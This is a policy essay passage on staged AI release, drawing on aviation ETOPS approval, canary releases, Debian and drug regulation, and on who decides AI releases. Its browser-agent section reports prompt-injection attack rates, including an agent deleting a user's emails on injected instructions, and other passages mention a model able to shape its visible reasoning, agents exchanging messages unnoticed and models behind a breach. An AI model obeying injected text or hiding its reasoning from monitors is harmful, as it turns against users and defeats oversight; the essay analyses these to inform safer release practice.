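Airlines also need approval to fly routes far from an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes the original path to approval. An airline needed 12 months of experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that level before it could fly 180. The FAA later let airlines substitute other evidence, such as simulated operations, and most approvals after that took this faster route.

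### How an aircraft can lose its approval

After approval, the manufacturers report on the fleet's reliability every month, or every quarter if its record is good enough. Under a separate FAA rule, they must issue instructions to airlines, when appropriate, to keep the worldwide shutdown rate within the limits. If the rate rises too high, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the aircraft's permission to fly extended routes.

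A small fleet can exceed the limit on engine shutdowns through bad luck, so the FAA won't revoke an airline's approval solely because its shutdown rate is high. In the agency's example, 100 two-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours in a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying under the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate 73,000 hours, so a single shutdown raises their rate to 0.014 and keeps them over the limit for a year. The FAA first checks whether the airline's fixes are working. If it finds a common cause or a fault in the airline's ETOPS programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval until the airline has corrected the problem.

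Other regulators have been more willing to act on a single event. The United Arab Emirates regulator's *CAAP 21* (2005), which follows European guidance, warns that one serious event could lead to immediate revocation. If an isolated problem doesn't justify revocation, it requires a plan within 30 days.

Even an engine shutdown, which seems easy to count, needed a careful definition. Airlines objected that the FAA's draft might include events in which nobody had shut the engine down. Under the final rule, an event counts as a shutdown if a pilot briefly cycles the engine's start control, even if the engine then runs normally, but not if the engine relights itself automatically. An AI developer that sets a maximum incident rate would likewise have to define an incident before the trial, or it could be tempted to choose a definition that leaves out inconvenient ones.

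The FAA can judge how reliable an engine will be over the ocean from all of the fleet's flying, including ordinary flights near airports. An engine shutdown near an airport provides nearly the same information as one over the ocean and is much less dangerous. A trial of an AI system among vetted users is also less dangerous than general release, but largely because it excludes the people most likely to cause harm, so it gives developers less evidence about that harm.

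### The Boeing 777, approved without the usual record

Boeing wanted to sell the 777 with permission for 180-minute diversions from its first day in service, before any airline had flown it. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out five substitutes for service experience:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, not just to make a shutdown survivable.
- It had to remove the causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft.
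- It had to run an engine through 3,000 cycles and an aircraft through 1,000 flights that imitated airline service.
- Failures during testing had to be no worse in number or kind than the FAA would expect from aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
- Boeing had to track problems and fix any that could affect the safety of extended flights before approval.

Two commenters on the proposal opposed 180-minute approval without service experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine derived from an older one, or 50,000 for new technology. A third pointed out that the required reliability was too high for a test programme to demonstrate statistically.

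The FAA agreed with the statistical point. If each test flight lasted five hours, a fleet exactly at the 0.02 limit would have one shutdown in about 5,000 flights, but 1,000 flights without a shutdown rule out only rates above about 15 in 5,000. So the FAA didn't use the tests to calculate a failure rate. It argued that most shutdowns come from basic flaws in design or manufacture, not from random failures, and that thorough testing can find those flaws. On aircraft it had already evaluated, 99 percent of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles.

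It also explained how early figures can mislead. Four months after the Airbus A320 entered service with one type of engine, the engine's shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit for 180 minutes. But the fleet had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the rate dropped below the limit as flying hours accumulated.

The FAA approved the first version of the 777 in May 1995, before the aircraft had carried a paying passenger. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing 777 Clears Key Hurdle* reported that the test aircraft had made more than 1,000 flights since the previous October and that such approvals had previously required two years of service. Norris reported that United Airlines flew 90 of the test cycles as a simulated airline operation. The approval covered only one make of engine. FlightGlobal reported that the version with General Electric engines needed its own 1,000-cycle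 test, which began on 30 March 1996, after the date Boeing had originally expected approval.

Boeing (2007) reported that the 777 fleet had made a million flights under the extended rules by May 2007. Boeing's count doesn't show the shutdown rate, but the FAA had enough confidence in the method to make it a permanent option that year. The manufacturer of an aircraft approved this way must report and resolve problems under a special system for the first 250,000 engine-hours, so some of the evidence comes after approval, as it does for drugs approved before full proof.

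AI developers can use part of this approach to test a model's own conduct. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks to look for faults in realistic work, much as Boeing did with the 777's test flights. The approach is weaker against misuse, because Boeing had decades of engine failures to learn from and its engines didn't face opponents who studied the tests for gaps.

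### Releasing software to a random few

Software companies face a milder version of this problem whenever they update a product, and many solve it by giving the new version to a small share of users first. Engineers call this a *canary release*, after the birds miners carried to detect gas. In O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, the part of the service that receives the change is the canary and the rest is the control. Engineers compare the two, then widen the release or reverse it.

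CloudKitchens, a company that runs kitchens for food delivery, describes its release procedure in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. It runs the new version in one partition and compares it with a matched baseline partition rather than the main service, so that it can catch problems that occur at startup, such as unusual memory use. Automatic checks compare the same measurements for both partitions. The system widens the release only after a longer period of good results, but reverses it quickly when a check starts to fail.

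It makes sense to reverse an update more readily than to spread it, because reversing a good update loses a little time, while spreading a bad one can affect everybody. Google Cloud describes a similar policy at Google, where a team that reasonably suspects an error in a new release reverses it first and investigates afterwards. The navigation service Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

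Random assignment solves part of the selection problem. If chance decides who gets the new version, the canary group should resemble everyone else, apart from random variation. A higher error rate in that group then probably comes from the update rather than from, for example, more adventurous users. The result also applies to the public, because the group is a fair sample of it. A developer that instead compares enthusiastic volunteers with ordinary customers can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the users.

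Even with random assignment, a trial can miss a large increase in a rare harm. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1 percent of its 10 million daily sessions, or 100,000, to a new version. If the new version raises the rate of ordinary errors from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, the company will see about 1,200 errors that day instead of 1,000, far more than chance would explain. But if it raises the rate of a serious harm from one in a million sessions to ten in a million, the company should expect only one case that day, with a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

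A small random group may also contain no attackers. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 90 percent chance of including none. The company would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and even then the attacker might do nothing during the trial.

If a capability is dangerous enough, a developer should not release it to a random sample of users, because the sample might include an attacker and reversing the release would not undo the harm. Random release therefore suits the study of harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as crashes or wrong answers. For severe misuse, the developer can randomise something less dangerous. For example, it can test a less sensitive classifier on a random half of its vetted laboratories to see how much legitimate work this unblocks.

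A comparison with the control group also shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one, not whether either is safe. A series of small declines might go unnoticed, much as small increases in credibility could have added up under OpenAI's approach to GPT-2.

### Debian's rules for promotion

Debian, a free operating system, promotes software by published rules. Developers upload new versions of each program, or package, to a distribution called *unstable*. Scripts then move packages into *testing*, from which Debian prepares its next stable release. Debian requires a package to meet these conditions:

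- It has spent 10, 5 or 2 days in unstable, depending on how urgent the update is.
- It is up to date on every type of processor for which Debian has previously built it in unstable.
- It has no release-critical bugs that the version in testing doesn't already have.
- The other packages it needs are in testing or can enter at the same time.
- Installing it doesn't break anything in testing.

According to Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions*, a package that does worse on automated tests than the version already in testing may have to wait longer to move into testing or not move at all, depending on the settings. The release manager can override the rules by accepting some breakage or removing the packages that would break.

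The waiting period for packages in Debian's unstable distribution is a weak test by itself, because ten days without a bug report means much less for a package with five users than for one with a million. People who run unstable also chose to, and probably tolerate faults better than most users. A developer that copied the rule for AI would do better to require a minimum amount of use than a minimum number of days.

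Debian's openness would be easier to copy. It publishes the status of every candidate for promotion, so anyone can see why a package has not been promoted. Anthropic published nothing comparable for Mythos.

### Claude's browser agent

Anthropic's browser agent, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome, is the AI release that most closely resembles these staged regimes. It can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms with the user's own logins. Its main danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an email to make the agent act against its user. Vetting users doesn't remove the attacker, because the user is usually the victim.

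Anthropic widened access in stages as it reported lower rates of successful attacks:

| Date | Who could use the agent | Anthropic's test | Successful attacks, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 11.2 percent |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5 |
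| About July or August 2026 | Subscribers to every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | None for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, 0.3 percent for Fable 5 |

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards. In one, Claude followed instructions in an email to delete the user's messages for security reasons, without asking the user first. Against a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic said it wanted to get the figures "much closer to zero" before wider release but didn't say how close.

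The 11.2 percent failure rate came from Anthropic's tests of the agent in its autonomous mode, and it applied only when somebody attacked. The software developer Willison (2025) called the rate catastrophic, and for an agent acting alone it surely was. By default, however, users had to approve risky actions such as purchases.

Anthropic's November announcement compared its old and improved safeguards on a new test. Attacks on an older model, Sonnet 4, succeeded 10.7 percent of the time with the old safeguards and 2.0 percent with the improved ones. For the newer Opus 4.5, the figures were 7.6 and 1.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safeguards and a smaller part from the new model. The earlier figure of 11.2 percent came from a different test, so the fall from 11.2 to 1.4 percent doesn't measure how much safer the agent had become. Anthropic acknowledged that even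 1 percent was a meaningful risk.

Before the final stage, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reported that a combination of known attack techniques succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time against the agent running on Opus 4.8. By the time Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attacks in the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company replaced the test with one using stronger attacks.

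On the harder test, attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7 percent of the time with the best safeguards available in November 2025, about 12 times the rate Anthropic had reported when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers. Those safeguards had cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths on the November test, but on the harder one they lowered the success rate only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had changed some of the model's settings between the tests. Still, the safeguards were probably much better at stopping attacks Anthropic knew about than ones it didn't.

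Opus 5 was a real improvement, since attacks on the same harder test succeeded only 3.8 percent of the time without additional safeguards. The zero percent success rate with safeguards calls for more caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios either. If each scenario is one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the true success rate. That bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Anthropic itself called prompt injection a moving target.

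The pilot couldn't have given a reliable attack rate for the public either. Anthropic asked for trusted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. This was a responsible precaution, but it left out the people attackers would most like to reach. Users also had to approve risky actions by default during the pilot. The final version approves actions itself if a classifier judges them safe, unless the user switches this off.

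Anthropic had a more realistic plan for the pilot, which was to use what it learned to find new attacks and train its safeguards. It said internal tests couldn't reproduce the full complexity of real browsing, and it later listed real-world monitoring among the sources of its training examples. A thousand users can reveal a type of attack that nobody in the company had imagined, but are far too few to show how rare successful attacks will be.

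None of the three announcements gives the number of real attacks that users encountered or how many succeeded, so the published case for each expansion rests on laboratory tests rather than the pilot's record. Those tests were probably the better evidence, because a small pilot would attract few attackers, but Anthropic could now add to them. With millions of sessions across its paid plans, it could publish how many confirmed attacks it has found and how often its monitors catch attacks it plants. Outsiders could then estimate how many real attacks it is missing.

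## Who decides: developers, evaluators and governments

Anthropic chose the tests for its browser agent, decided that the results were good enough and opened the product to its customers. In aviation, manufacturers and airlines supply the reliability record, but the FAA sets the limit, judges the record and grants permission. Both decisions involve four roles:

- *Setting the criterion* means deciding what a developer must show before release.
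- *Judging the evidence* means deciding whether the developer has shown it.
- *Authorising release* means giving the final go-ahead.
- *Vetoing* means stopping or delaying a release that others want to go ahead with.

People often confuse the roles of developers, evaluators and governments. A government laboratory that tests a model and finds no serious problem hasn't authorised the model's release if the developer could have released it without the test. A committee with a veto may be unable to use it in practice if nobody shows the committee the evidence in time.

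### Who holds each role inside the companies

At OpenAI, the *Safety Advisory Group*, a panel of leaders from across the company, judges the evidence. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, and the company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safeguards Report informed both the group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the model's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The published summary leaves out details that might help attackers, so outsiders can't check the whole case.

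At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee holds the veto and can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee has belonged to the nonprofit that oversees the company since OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this arrangement in return for permitting the restructuring. They also secured a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety.

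The committee has used its power to delay models, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. He didn't explain which models the committee delayed or why.

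But the committee is less independent than its powers suggest. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. It's unclear whether anyone told the members about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI also sets its own criterion. According to OpenAI, its lawyers oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and it shows important ones to the committee "for oversight". California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the framework, so the state helps to enforce a standard the company wrote.

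Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the final decision on deployment to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Under the current version, outsiders review some of Anthropic's risk reports.

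At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to approve the safety case. An earlier version of the company's framework named its AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the criterion | The company | The board, after consulting the Trust (May 2025 policy) | The company |
| Judges the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (May 2025 policy), with outside review of some risk reports since 2026 | A corporate governance body |
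| Authorises release | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (May 2025 policy) | A corporate governance body |
| Can veto | Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the board, as with any decision | Presumably Google, its parent company |

In these documents, outsiders at most help judge the evidence. The OpenAI committee, which can stop the company's releases, comes closest to an outside veto, although all but one of its members also help run the company.

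### What outside testers can and can't do

CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, made in 2024 and since renegotiated. The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after public release. But they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

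An outside tester can find a problem and still have no say in what happens next. UK AISI examined how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and found that Astra followed instructions about the form and content of its written reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That ability could help a model hide its intentions.

UK AISI had limited time and could not complete tests in which Astra acts on its own over many steps, so it made no overall claim about whether Astra could be monitored. OpenAI published these caveats in the system card on the day it released the model.

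The developer can also shape what counts as a finding. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra before its release. OpenAI gave them better access than an ordinary attacker has by showing them which safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met the exercise's severity criteria, but those criteria depended on OpenAI's own policies on what its safeguards should block.

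OpenAI deserves credit for inviting these testers, since its Frontier Governance Framework states only that the company "may" seek outside advice. But when outside testing is at a developer's discretion, the developer can stop inviting testers it finds inconvenient.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the US government a larger part in judging the evidence. Section 3 of Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these elements:

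- A classified benchmark measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as a *covered frontier model*.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government may work together to choose the partners who get early access.

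The section also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models.

The order's 30 days come before release to partners, but press reports often got this wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, placed them before public release. The difference matters whenever a developer starts with a restricted tier. Suppose it plans to admit partners on 1 October and the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could have the model from 1 September. If the 30 days ended with public release, the government would get the model on 2 October, a day after the partners and too late to help choose them.

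The order is only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that developers can't refuse the designation, even if they decline to hand over a model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He's right about the rule, but the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer refused to share, so it probably depends on cooperation until the model is released.

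A larger limitation is that the order sets no criterion for release. The NSA's threshold identifies models that are dangerous at hacking, regardless of how good their safeguards are. The order also leaves out biological weapons and a model's own misconduct. A developer could therefore complete the whole process without anyone in government deciding whether its safeguards were good enough.

The Congressional Research Service says the process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The framework faced its first test before the agencies had finished writing it.

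### GPT-5.6: a preview for about 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing the government its new model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

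A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6, including the most capable version, Sol, to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the launch to be so small. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reported customer-by-customer approval. OpenAI itself wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

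In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. It didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default. It had accepted the limits because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

OpenAI could probably have released Sol to the public at once under its own criterion. It had judged that Sol fell short of its Critical threshold. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI also thought the safeguards were its strongest so far, but cited the remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

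CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*). Late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday 9 July. The preview lasted 13 days.

The White House rejected this account. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order's clause on licensing and said that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

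That may be legally correct, but it doesn't account for the pressure OpenAI was under. The clause establishes only that its own section of the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and earlier in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. OpenAI had just seen this happen to its main rival, so it was unlikely to treat a White House request as an ordinary suggestion. Quartz (2026) concluded that the restricted rollout went beyond the voluntary framework because it produced a government-curated access list.

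So the administration had something close to a veto but denied having it, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If criminals had misused GPT-5.6 in July, the White House could have said that OpenAI chose to release it, and OpenAI could have said that the government had tested it first. If the delay had kept a hospital from finding a flaw in its systems, each could have blamed the other.

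It is also unclear what the 13 days achieved. Twenty approved companies could show OpenAI how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work, which was one of OpenAI's stated aims, but almost nothing about what criminals would attempt. CAISI's tests could have provided better evidence about criminal use, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor the White House's reported statement specified a result GPT-5.6 had to achieve.

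### The August framework

The agencies finished their framework by 4 August, when officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to take part. The administration didn't plan to publish the document, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

People familiar with the meeting described parts of the framework to reporters. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, though one source said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days and should wait until it is nearly ready to launch. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews the model. During the review, it stays in a high-security environment,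 and even the developer's own employees may have limited access.

Reviewing a model close to launch has an advantage, because the finished product is a better guide to what the public will get than an early version, especially if the developer is still adding safeguards. But reviewers who first see a model a month before launch will find it harder to ask for basic changes, since the developer will already have signed up customers and reserved computing capacity. When many officials share a review, each can also assume that another has checked the most important point.

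Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which is odd because a developer can't recall downloaded weights. A US framework could do little about Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 in any case. Smaller American developers were divided over whether the omission would spare them delays or push customers towards closed models that seem to have government approval.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work so that people could see and question it.

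Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to hide the relevant skills, and attackers could learn which methods worry the government most. But this doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. The White House could publish the definition of a covered model, the names of the agencies involved, the deadline for a reply and the number of models reviewed without revealing any test questions.

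### GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra should have been the clearest test of the new framework, because OpenAI considered it more dangerous than GPT-5.6. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay in releasing Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

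On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It presented this as its own judgement under its own framework and mentioned no government clearance. Two days later it released Astra, first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

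In June, the government reportedly approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, even though OpenAI had rated the model below its Critical threshold. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical but opened it to the public on what it described as its own decision. The government may have reviewed Astra quietly during August, and the new framework may have made a public dispute unnecessary. Alternatively, the government may have asked for less than it did in June. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the framework is unpublished.

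The same is true of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The executive order doesn't require the government or the developer to announce that the NSA has designated a model, that officials have reviewed it, or what they concluded. A developer could complete the full review or skip it, and its customers might not know which. For most of the autumn's releases, the public could therefore see only the developer's decision.

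### The case for letting developers decide

The argument for leaving the decision to developers assumes that they know their systems better than anyone else, that they have a reason to be careful because a disastrous release would hurt them too, and that they will hold a model back when the evidence is unfavorable.

Developers usually know their own systems best. OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and its internal safety policies while they attacked it, which few outsiders could do. But even developers can understand their systems poorly. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed its agents exchanging messages in May but didn't understand what this meant. After the July breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

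The second premise is weaker, because a developer receives the income from a release but pays for only part of the damage. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $200 million and add a 1 percent chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the public would be better off if the developer waited. But suppose the developer would lose at most $10 billion, because it could go bankrupt or because nobody could prove its model was involved. Its expected loss is then $100 million, so it gains by releasing early.

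Evidence supports the third premise. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its board committee has delayed other models. Holding back a model becomes harder when rivals don't do the same. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections.

That argument may be right, but it undermines the case for letting developers decide. If a careful company can wait only if its rivals do, someone has to be able to make a rule for all of them. A developer that writes its own rule can also rewrite it when following it would hurt the business. It may do so in good faith, because people who have spent a year building a model tend to find the reasons for releasing it persuasive.

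### The case for letting the government decide

A government can bind every developer in its territory, so careful developers needn't fall behind the others. Its officials don't earn anything from an early release. It may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as which weaknesses foreign hackers are looking for or which power stations still run vulnerable software. And since the public would suffer from a bad decision, it seems right that whoever decides should answer to the public.

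The most obvious worry is the government's competence. OpenAI's experts had to stay in Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6, which suggests that the government relied partly on the developer to understand what it was testing. Such reliance isn't disqualifying, because aviation and drug regulators also depend on company data, but they have large permanent staffs and decades of practice. The NSA surely has the skill to judge a hacking tool, but it is less clear why an intelligence agency should know how much a delay would harm a school or a laboratory. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes the final designation, instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part.

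The government also has conflicts of interest. The NSA defends American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Three days after the executive order, President Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry on making the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that is already using a powerful model may not mind if general release is delayed. It could also be tempted to approve a dangerous model quickly if the developer is one of its important suppliers.

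Control over early access also creates room for favouritism. A security company that gets a new model two weeks before its competitors can find flaws first and win customers from them. Under the June order, the government may help choose who gets that advantage, and the list of partners under the August framework is secret. Favouritism can happen without corruption, because officials will naturally think first of large companies they already know. The June order does, however, name rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get access to advanced cyber tools.

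Officials may also be too cautious. People will blame them if a model they approved helps cause a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the security patches that defenders didn't write because the model was late. A secret process makes this worse, since the developer and its customers can't show that a delay was unreasonable.

These objections apply much more strongly to the informal process of June than to government decisions in general. A civilian agency with published criteria, a deadline and a duty to give reasons could still make mistakes, but developers could challenge them and a legislature could correct them. Such an agency is politically harder to create than a voluntary programme. Axios reported that disagreement within the administration about how strict to make the June order had already delayed it for weeks.

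### The case for an independent body

Some people want neither the developer nor the government in power to judge the evidence. A neutral staged release board could do this instead. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's argument even when they accept its conclusion.

An independent body would need funding that doesn't depend on the companies it judges, enough access and time, and some way to get its findings acted on. Current testers often lack these. UK AISI comes closest to independent funding because it is publicly funded, but its work on Astra shows how easily a tester can fall short on access or time. Getting findings acted on is probably the hardest, because a body with no formal power can only publish its concerns and hope that customers, journalists or legislators take notice.

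Giving an independent body formal power over release is a problem because nobody elected its members. If a private board could keep a useful medicine-discovery tool from millions of people, they would reasonably ask who gave it that right. Few people have the expertise to serve on such a body, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. It therefore seems better for the independent body to judge the evidence in public and for an accountable agency to hold the veto.

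In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer that built a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one.

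Evaluators inside the company would partly solve the problem of time, because they could follow a model for months instead of receiving it shortly before launch. They might also notice warning signs such as the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in May. But people who work beside a development team every day can come to share its outlook, so they would need an employer outside the company and a protected way to report what they find. Amodei's government veto also applies to training, so it would not by itself settle who decides whether a restricted model is ready for the public.

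David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. That suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor. But a law could exempt developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones, and the argument for outside testing can still be right even if the person making it might profit.

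### How drug approval divides the roles

Drug regulation has a well-tested division of labour. In the United States, the company that wants to sell a new medicine pays for the trials and submits the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, judges whether the drug is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and the company can't sell it without approval. The FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice but doesn't have to follow it.

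AI developers could supply the evidence in the same way, because they have the models, the computers and the money. If someone else judged the results, the public would not have to trust the developers' conclusions. The agency would also have to take responsibility for its decision, which the White House refused to do for GPT-5.6.

Two differences make the rest of the FDA's process hard to copy for AI. A drug trial can measure benefits and side effects in patients like those who will later take the drug, but the worst harm from an AI model may come from someone who sets out to misuse it, and no trial would admit such a person. An FDA review also usually takes many months, and the drug stays the same during that time. AI models change faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and developers adjust their safeguards even more often. An AI agency would probably have to examine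 a developer's methods and safeguards in advance, much as the FAA did with Boeing's 777 programme, and use the final weeks before release to check what had changed in the new model.

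## Review dates and automatic expiry

Whoever restricts an AI model also has to decide when to look at the restriction again, and what happens if nobody does. Regulators, developers and software projects have three ways of handling this:

- In a *promise to review*, someone undertakes to reconsider a restriction but sets no date for a decision. OpenAI made one in 2021, when it opened GPT-3 to everyone but kept its ban on adult content until its filters improved.
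- In a *scheduled review*, someone has to assess the restriction by a fixed date. The restriction stays in force unless somebody then decides to change it.
- Under *expiry by default*, a restriction or a trial ends on a set date unless someone justifies continuing it.

| Arrangement | Who has to make the case | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to review | Whoever wants the restriction changed | It continues, and nobody has missed a deadline |
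| Scheduled review | Someone has to report, but whoever wants a change still has to argue for it | It continues, but the missed deadline is on record |
| Expiry by default | Whoever wants the restriction or trial to continue | It ends |

When a restriction expires automatically, more people get access, but when a trial does, its participants lose access. A developer could therefore use an expiry date to force itself either to open a model or to close one.

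### The legal test for restricting a drug

US drug law has one of the longest records of scheduled review. The FDA can require a *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (REMS), a safety programme for a drug with serious risks. The mildest programmes only give patients a leaflet. The strictest are the closest medical equivalent of a restricted tier. They include *elements to assure safe use*, which can limit who prescribes the drug, which pharmacies dispense it and which patients receive it.

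Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (REMS), the FDA may require a REMS if one is needed to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency must consider how many people will probably use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug is expected to help, how long they will take it, how serious the side effects are, and whether the active ingredient is new.

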